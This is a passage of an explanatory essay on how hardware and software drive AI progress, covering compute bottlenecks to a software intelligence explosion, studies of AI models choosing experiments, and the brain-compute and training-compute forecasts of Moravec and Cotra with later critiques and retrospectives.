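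| Known ideas pay off only on larger machines | Has little advantage | Gains stop once people have used the ideas that suit current machines |
| Larger machines allow the experiments that find ideas | Has its full advantage, but researchers could not have found it earlier | Discoveries slow down |
| Researchers work on whichever input is scarce | Has a large advantage if programmers had neglected efficiency | Software progress speeds up |

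**Independent ideas.** Textbook algorithms fit this explanation best, because researchers usually find them by mathematical reasoning, with little need for computer experiments. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time, but the share fell in later decades while hardware kept getting faster. Gomory's cutting planes also fit, because the lack of a fair test held the technique back more than slow computers did. But this explanation makes the similar rates a coincidence unless software and hardware gains have a common cause. Hanson considered whether digital technologies might simply improve quickly, but noted that many have not.

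Software and hardware can improve at similar rates without coincidence when algorithms save more compute on larger problems, as the list problem shows. With an amount of compute C, the n³ method can handle lists of length C^(1/3). At that length, the newer method saves a factor of n², which equals C^(2/3). Each thousandfold increase in compute therefore makes the newer method's advantage a hundred times larger, without any new discovery. On a logarithmic scale, software gains two-thirds as much as hardware, which is within Grace's range.

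Machine learning shows a similar pattern. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM added 28% as much as larger training runs did, again on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress in language models. Logic solvers provide further support, since about half their improvement appeared only when new programs ran on new machines. Chess is a counterexample, because Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a PC from the early 1990s.

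**Experiments.** Chess fits this explanation better, because Stockfish's developers relied on billions of test games. Barnett found that the compute used to develop new language-model techniques grew 2.53-fold a year, excluding techniques that needed almost none. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. They may not have needed to, since people with larger computers tend to run larger experiments. Barnett estimates that a group with just eight H100 chips could have developed about half of the techniques.

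Hanson proposed testing this explanation by comparing two kinds of algorithms. Chips had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another but were still improving at doing many steps at once, so if experiments drive discovery, progress should have slowed for step-by-step algorithms and continued for parallel ones. Li and colleagues report that step-by-step algorithms peaked in the 1970s and parallel ones in the 1980s, long before Hanson wrote. This is evidence against the explanation for textbook algorithms, but only weak evidence about machine learning, where researchers depend much more on experiments.

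**Scarcity.** The PDP-11 transformer is a small example of scarcity making efficiency essential, because its programmer had very little computing power. Barnett expects limits on compute would similarly push researchers towards smaller experiments and more efficient methods.

Evidence from whole fields is harder to interpret. Between 2012 and 2019, compute per dollar grew slowly, perhaps three- to fivefold at the rate AI Impacts reported, while the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell by a factor of 44. That fits the scarcity explanation, but the gain could also reflect the many more people working on neural networks after AlexNet's success. Their budgets also grew, so they had more compute for experiments even though prices fell slowly.

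For machine learning, the evidence best supports a mix of two explanations, that some ideas become useful at large scale and that researchers find others through experiments. In both cases, software progress depends partly on hardware.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly overestimated the value of building human knowledge into their programs. Doing so helped for a while, but as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes his argument, breakthroughs more often came from simple algorithms that could use growing amounts of compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, is a good example.

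One reply is that people have to discover the methods that use compute well. Faster computers alone did little for plain backtracking in logic solvers, and Go programs only began using Monte Carlo tree search years after hardware was fast enough for it. Researchers also had to invent the transformer before developers could benefit from its better scaling.

This reply is compatible with a modest version of Sutton's argument, that researchers should look for methods whose advantage grows with compute. But the modest version attributes less of the progress to hardware, and it is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Sutton's warning about human knowledge also has exceptions. Deep Blue beat Kasparov after IBM's team had added more chess knowledge, and KataGo learned faster with a training target that makes sense only in games like Go.

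### Whether software can improve on fixed hardware

If AI systems take over AI research, they might improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. One main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. Davidson examines this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for the research organization Forethought.

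Economists describe such cases with a formula in which one input can partly replace another. With equal weights, it is

research progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. If ρ is −0.2, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, progress can be at most (½)^(−5), or 32, times as fast as today. Davidson's note gives a limit of about 30 for the same value of ρ, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. That would still be a year's progress every 12 days. The exact figure is not very reliable, because it applies the formula far outside the range economists have observed.

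Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which is how easily one can replace the other. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress however much labour is available, but if it is above 1, enough labour can make up for the shortage.

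The estimate depends on how the laboratories responded to prices. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and a laboratory responds by doubling its compute per employee, the elasticity is 1. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which implies about six times as much compute per employee for the same price change. On this estimate, research labour could replace compute fairly easily.

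But a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so in a second version Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run on models close in size to its best ones. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

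The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware is possible only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also have set one off, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is much easier to meet.

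Compute could also limit progress after researchers have found an idea. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that improvements that work best in large training runs are hard to exploit without more compute. It also argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting them makes an intelligence explosion look more likely. Some newer models leave out the compute needed for experiments, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which examines when AI labour can replace human labour.

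### AI systems that choose experiments

Researchers can learn more from a fixed amount of compute by choosing better experiments, or by running small experiments and extrapolating. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a laboratory can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a constant saving like this doesn't remove the compute limit, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating could ease it.

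*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training text or training a language model. The model or human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The study recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

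Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score with less than half the chip time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3 months since then. Their final scores, which don't account for how quickly a model reached them, doubled about every 15 months throughout.

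This is direct evidence that better research judgement can replace some experimental compute, at least in small experiments, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could do without large ones. The tasks also gave quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

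The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a new component. Progress could slow if further gains require new ideas. But the experts' submissions contained no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

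## Moravec's forecast: dating human-level AI from the brain's processing speed

In the 1970s John McCarthy thought that the computers in his Stanford laboratory were already fast enough for human-level AI, and that researchers lacked only the theory. His student Hans Moravec thought the computers were about a million times too slow. To forecast when they would be fast enough, Moravec later estimated how much computation the brain does and extended the trend in computer prices to the year when a machine that could match it would be cheap.

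McCarthy's view went back to the beginning of the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, their request for support for AI's founding workshop, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that existing computers might be too slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. They wrote, however, that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but an inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines.

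Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that a lack of computing power was holding AI back. McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times faster, which was a thousand times the speedup Moravec considered necessary. He also thought existing computers could reach human level if people programmed them well enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

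Three decades later, McCarthy still held this view, writing in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough. He argued that if a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers don't yet understand how to do the task efficiently.

Moravec worked on robot vision, where the shortage of computing power was obvious. By 1980 his laboratory's robot, the Stanford Cart, could find its way around obstacles, but it took five hours to cover 30 metres. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) explains that a single image filled the memory of a 1 MIPS computer, and serious analysis of it took hours. In *Ripples and Puddles*, from the same year, Moravec conceded that the claim that existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing".

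Moravec also offered an explanation for why his colleagues overrated their machines. Computers had beaten people at arithmetic since the 1950s, but people are very bad at arithmetic, using billions of neurons to handle about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would calculate a million times faster than an early computer.

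### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) blames shrinking budgets for keeping AI programs at about 1 MIPS for three decades. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. As the price of computing fell, they bought more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

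After 1990 the machines got faster and AI started to work better. By the late 1990s programs could read text and recognize speech, and robot vehicles had driven across countries. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, so the same proof would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS. Moravec concluded from cases like these in 1998 that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers.

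The timing fits, but programs were improving in the same years. In 1992, Moravec's laboratory found tricks that cut the computation needed to make three-dimensional maps for robots by a factor of a hundred. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement is two-thirds as large as the thousandfold gain in his robots' computing power between 1980 and 2000. Software therefore contributed a good deal even in robot vision, Moravec's best example of a field held back by hardware.

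Hanson objected that the examples were not typical, because many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which seemed to need fast computers, and had chosen problems where they expected a program's knowledge to be the limit. Moravec replied that human intelligence needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. GPT-3 later used both. Its 300 billion tokens of training text come to roughly a terabyte, and most of the people who wrote that text did not intend it for training an AI.

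### Whose hardware sets the pace

Hanson asked whether progress follows the typical researcher's computer or the largest one, and Moravec sketched a model in reply. He supposed that a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, that the computer starts at 100 MIPS, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. If computing power doubles yearly for the same price, an ordinary researcher's computer is fast enough in year 20. Firing researchers and spending their salaries on hardware brings the date forward.

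| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2× | Year 19 |
| 125 | 8× | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100× | Year 14 |

These dates assume that the remaining researchers could make every discovery in time, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error. He argued that AI needs many people experimenting, each with a computer, so in effect progress depends on the power of the typical machine. This reasoning implies that the number of experiments also limits progress.

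Hanson noted that the model omitted how many trials AI would take and what each would cost. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

Moravec argued from evolution that the software would be ready. He estimated that natural selection produced human intelligence in at most 10^18 survival experiments, including failures. He thought engineers could also reach it in small steps, each of which would pay for itself by producing a better commercial robot. This argument makes eventual success likely, but it doesn't explain why the software would be finished in the same decade as the hardware.

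### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started his estimate of the brain's computing power with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it does and had written programs that do something similar.

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
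3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. It was his third estimate, and each was about ten times the one before.

| Year | Basis | Operations per second | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
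| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | About 2030, for $1,000 |

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the processing speed needed for human-level AI tenfold and cut the assumed budget for the computer to a tenth. His forecast date hardly changed, because computer prices had begun to fall faster.

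The third step is the weakest, and Moravec later called it a "risky extrapolation". Sandberg objected that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too low, but a smaller ratio makes it too high. Sandberg also counted signals between columns, the small groups of neurons that make up the brain's outer layer. With 10^14 links between columns, 100 signals a second on each link, and one instruction per signal, a computer would need 10 billion MIPS to match the brain.

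Moravec defended volume as the better measure because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He argued that counting signals measures the brain's activity rather than the useful result. He admitted that the retina might do either more or less computation for its size than the rest of the brain.

Sandberg's two methods give estimates ranging from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. If computing power for a given price doubles every year, as it did in the late 1990s, that range covers 13 years of progress. At the slower rate that AI Impacts reported for the 2010s, it covers 40 to 64 years.

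### Deep Blue as a check on the estimate

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's processing speed. He counted each position Deep Blue examined as 16,000 instructions, which put the machine at about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only about a thirtieth of his brainpower to a task as unnatural as chess, which would explain why the two were nearly evenly matched.

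But Stockfish 8 needs only about 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level, some 44,000 times less than Deep Blue used. If we substitute that figure for Deep Blue's, Kasparov's brain played chess at an efficiency of one part in 1.5 million. If we instead keep the efficiency at one-thirtieth, his whole brain had a capacity of about 2,000 MIPS, which is Moravec's estimate for two retinas. Neither is a believable measurement of the brain. Even if Hippke's figure of 68 MIPS is ten times too low, the gap with Deep Blue is still more than 4,000-fold.

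Moravec therefore could not infer anything about Kasparov from Deep Blue's speed, which was a property of IBM's program. This weakens the support for his yardstick but doesn't refute it, because the retina estimate never depended on chess. A 44,000-fold saving is also harder to imagine in edge detection, where Moravec allowed only 100 instructions per detection. It remains doubtful whether the yardstick holds for the rest of the brain, whose work may be more like chess than edge detection.

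McCarthy's prediction about chess held up better. In a 1978 encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that champion-level chess without excessive computation would require new ideas. In 2007 he still expected programs that would play at human level with far less computation. Stockfish fits the prediction, although it saves computation through better search, and McCarthy had hoped for programs that worked more like human players.

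### Carlsmith's range and a modern chip

The most thorough later estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith compared four methods:

- estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does
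- scaling up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did
- using the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
- working from how much information the brain's cells pass to each other

The first method gives roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s. If we treat an instruction as one FLOP, Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second falls within the first method's range.

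One Nvidia H100, the 2022 chip that Karpathy rented for about $3 an hour, reaches Carlsmith's middle figure at peak speed. Chips usually run at 30–50% of peak, so sustaining that figure would take two or three H100s and cost $6 to $10 an hour. Sustaining the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range would take a few per cent of one chip, and the highest would take 200 to 330 chips.

### Yudkowsky's objection

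Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that no estimate of the brain's processing speed can be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an invented conversation with Moravec and later forecasters.

In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first of these. As knowledge grows, a mind takes less computing power, and AI arrives when the rising supply meets that falling requirement. Measuring the brain isn't enough to work out that date.

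Yudkowsky points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast step-by-step machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but they often can't imitate it. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that somebody could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses, but he doesn't think this lets us predict when it will happen either.

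The chess comparison supports him, since no study of Kasparov's brain would have predicted how much computation Stockfish would save. The comparison with electricity goes too far, because researchers had to wait for enough compute to train Go programs and language models, while 20 watts of power was already available. An estimate of the brain's computation therefore gives some indication of when AI might become feasible, even if it is a poor guide to the exact year.

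In the comments, Carl Shulman argued that compute deserves the most weight in a forecast because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy answered that a steady workforce still produces a growing stock of algorithms, so knowledge can grow quickly even if the workforce doesn't. Paul Christiano thought forecasts based on biology had done fairly well compared with the alternatives, and that Moravec's looked more reasonable in hindsight than Yudkowsky's own from ten years later. Yudkowsky had written in 1999 that the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level was 2020.

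*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on a later forecast, largely agrees with Shulman. It attributes AI progress since 2020 mainly to compute and finds no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had expected to upset such calculations.

### Which year Moravec predicted

Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, which would make the forecast a clear failure. Christiano and the writer Gwern objected that the real Moravec had not predicted this. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to match that speed by 2030. Another commenter pointed to a passage in the book where Moravec predicts "human equivalence" in 40 years, or 2028. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have moved the date between 1988 and 1998, after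 seeing ten more years pass.

The critics have the stronger case. In 2004, Moravec gave the 1988 book's forecast as 2020 or 2030, and in his 1998 paper he explained why the supercomputer date was not the relevant one. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected human-level machines to make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000.

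Yudkowsky's essay also misdates the first supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second, placing it in 2008. According to Moravec, several existed in the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The first machine to reach 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundred times that speed, appeared in 2008.

### How the forecast compares with what happened

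The next table shows when hardware reached brain-compute parity, the point at which a machine performs as many operations per second as the brain is estimated to. All speeds are peak speeds. The supercomputer dates are based on 64-bit arithmetic, while the chips reach the two higher speeds only with the lower-precision numbers that neural networks use.

| Estimate for the brain | First supercomputer | First single chip |
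|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) | Early 2000s | 2016 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 2005 | 2017 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, 2020) | 2008 | 2022 |

Graphics cards costing between $1,000 and $2,000 passed 10^14 FLOP/s in the early 2020s, so Moravec's hardware forecast was about right, though ordinary processors are still far slower.

A supercomputer first reached 10^14 operations per second in 2005, when Monte Carlo tree search did not yet exist and Go programs played like weak amateurs. A single chip reached that speed in 2017. By then Go programs had overtaken the best human players, but no program could write a passable essay. By late 2026 AI systems had settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and were choosing machine-learning experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. For intellectual work, a forecast of human-level AI in cheap machines in the 2020s therefore looks very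 good, and much better than the forecasts of many of Moravec's colleagues, who expected it to take centuries.

Moravec's date has held up much better than his method. The method also gave dates for simpler minds, which provide more ways to test it. In 2000, he expected that perhaps by 2010 there would be robots with 5,000 MIPS, comparable to a lizard's brain, that people could program for almost any simple chore. Mouse-like, monkey-like and finally human-like robots would follow as computers improved. PCs passed 5,000 MIPS before 2010, but the general-purpose chore robot did not appear. He also expected abstract reasoning to come last, built on a robot's understanding of the physical world, but AI systems learned to reason from text without first mastering simple physical chores.

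The computation GPT-3 needs doesn't match Moravec's estimate either. GPT-3 needs less than 2% of his 10^14 operations a second to produce five tokens a second, a little faster than speech. Training it would have taken a century on a machine that ran at 10^14 operations a second. One of the factory training computers that Moravec expected, 1,000 times as powerful, could have done it in about five weeks. But he dated human-level AI from the computation needed to run a mind, which turned out to be a smaller obstacle than training.

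A forecast like Moravec's could easily get the date right for the wrong reasons. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast, but put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. The two forecasts agree on the decade only because Kurzweil assumed that the price of computing would fall faster than Moravec did. In 2023, $1,000 bought roughly a hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil had predicted.

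McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s has held up less well than Moravec's date. With the best methods of 2026, matching GPT-2's benchmark score requires up to 9 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take a 1 MIPS machine almost 3 million years. McCarthy could have answered that a program built on real understanding wouldn't need to learn everything from text. Nobody has written such a program, so his claim remains untested, but every general-purpose system that has come close to human ability has used far more computation than he thought necessary.

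## Cotra's forecast: dating transformative AI from the compute needed to train it

A computer as fast as the brain is useful only with a program to run on it, and developers now make most AI programs by training them. A machine with Moravec's estimate of brain speed could have run GPT-3 easily, but training it would have taken a century. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the compute needed to train an AI system rather than to run one.

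Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with her, defines this as a model that would make the economy grow at about 30% a year instead of 3%. She estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it.

### Six estimates of the training compute

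Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made six estimates from comparisons with biology and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What determines the compute | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Each training example covers 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
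| Genome | Few parameters, but each example covers 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each example covers 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each example covers 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

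The lifetime anchor multiplies Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, by the billion seconds in 32 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She then ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used, since none had produced a transformative model. That raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

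For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which does 10,000 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, they would have done 10^41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* estimates from the energy available to living things that the total was at most 2 × 10^40. The difference hardly affects the forecast, because the evolution anchor has a weight of only 10%.

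The neural network anchors account for most of the weight. They assume a model that uses 10^16 FLOP for every second of experience, ten times as much as the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. For these models, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute per second of experience and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes no more than a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to manage a company.

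The middle of the medium-horizon range is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. With single central values, the formula gives

10^16 × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra's median is about a seventh of this, presumably because she combined a range of values for each input.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution had improved that ability over generations lasting months or years. But developers might be able to shorten the horizon by having models imitate experts, using human ratings as early feedback, or training models on short steps of reasoning that the models could then combine.

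The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model that compact. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of a model's training would need the long horizon.

### From a requirement to a date

Effective compute grows when developers spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes Cotra's projections for all three. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

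Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. At her rough price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, and with prices halving every 2.5 years, that would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Spending, prices and algorithms then contribute factors of about 1.41, 1.32 and 1.26 a year, or 2.35 together. For the medium-horizon anchor, the waiting time is

log(3 × 10^34 / 4 × 10^26) / log(2.35) ≈ 21 years

which gives 2046. The limit on spending would take effect in the early 2040s and delay the date to about 2048. The next table leaves that limit out and shows how the date changes with the growth rate.

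| Growth in effective compute | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35-fold a year | 2037 | 2046 | 2056 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 2033 | 2039 | 2045 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |

The choice between a short and a long horizon changes the date by 19 years at the slowest rate and by seven years at the fastest, even though their compute requirements differ by a factor of 10 million.

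Cotra's full model combined all the anchors and gave an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Other inputs she considered reasonable gave very different results. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her chances of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones. The conservative inputs put the median at 2090.

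Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also expected slower growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of compute than Cotra did. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their forecasts from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. They expected spending to take 8.4 years to double and the price of compute to take 4.1 years to halve, though they expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. Their figures moved the model's median to about 2090. Their forecast for the largest training run by the end of 2024, $35 million, was already too low in 2023. Cotra had meanwhile brought her own median forward to 2040.

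Tom Davidson extended the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his version AI takes over tasks gradually, which attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so AI takes over the later tasks faster. This feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his forecast as about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all.

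### The forecast against events

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their biggest mistake was assuming algorithmic progress of roughly 30% a year, when Epoch AI measured about 200%.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, or a gain of 68% a year. She lowered the rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet test progress towards a transformative model. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model. Keeping the 68% rate would have moved the medium-horizon date from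 2046 to 2041, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the error.

Alexander took his figures from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, but the report card gives different totals. It compares measured growth of about 12-fold a year with an assumed 2.5-fold, close to the 2.35 that follows from Cotra's inputs after 2025. Alexander's 3.6 is also his figure for the measured growth of physical compute alone, so he may have mixed up the two.

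The difference affects how much of the error to attribute to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall with Alexander's figures and about half with Crox's. Most of the rest comes from spending, which Crox estimates grows about 2.5-fold a year, while Cotra assumes only about 1.4-fold a year from 2025.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when run with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox found that the faster growth alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to lower the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

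Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the work in AI research and had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to full automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so starting from 2.5% would take an increase of about 200,000 times. With both changes, the interactive model gave a date of late 2028, and Crox's average over several scenarios was 2030. The 2.5% is a judgement that Crox admits is hard to base on data, so the corrected date depends on a new guess about the compute requirement as well as on measured growth rates.

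### What AI could do by late 2026

When Alexander wrote his review, AI systems could do tasks that take a person hours and were close to managing a full day's work. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cotra had again been too cautious, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the forecasts she made on 14 January for software engineering in 2026 already seemed "much too conservative" the following month.

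If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, training the largest models of late 2026 took the equivalent of roughly 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the lifetime anchor, but only about a seventh of the short-horizon median and 1/20,000 of the medium-horizon median.

Developers have therefore produced systems that can work for a day, using far less compute than Cotra associated with day-long training horizons. They did this partly by methods she had listed. The models first learn from short-horizon text prediction, and reasoning models then learn to build long answers out of short steps. This favours the lower anchors, although a system that finishes a day of programming may still lack the ability to learn a new job as a person does.

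Cotra's forecast has not strictly failed, because her definition of transformative AI requires much more than passing tests of human-level skill, and the world economy is growing nowhere near 30% a year. But if the medium-horizon anchor is right and effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers will have enough to train transformative AI in about 2031.

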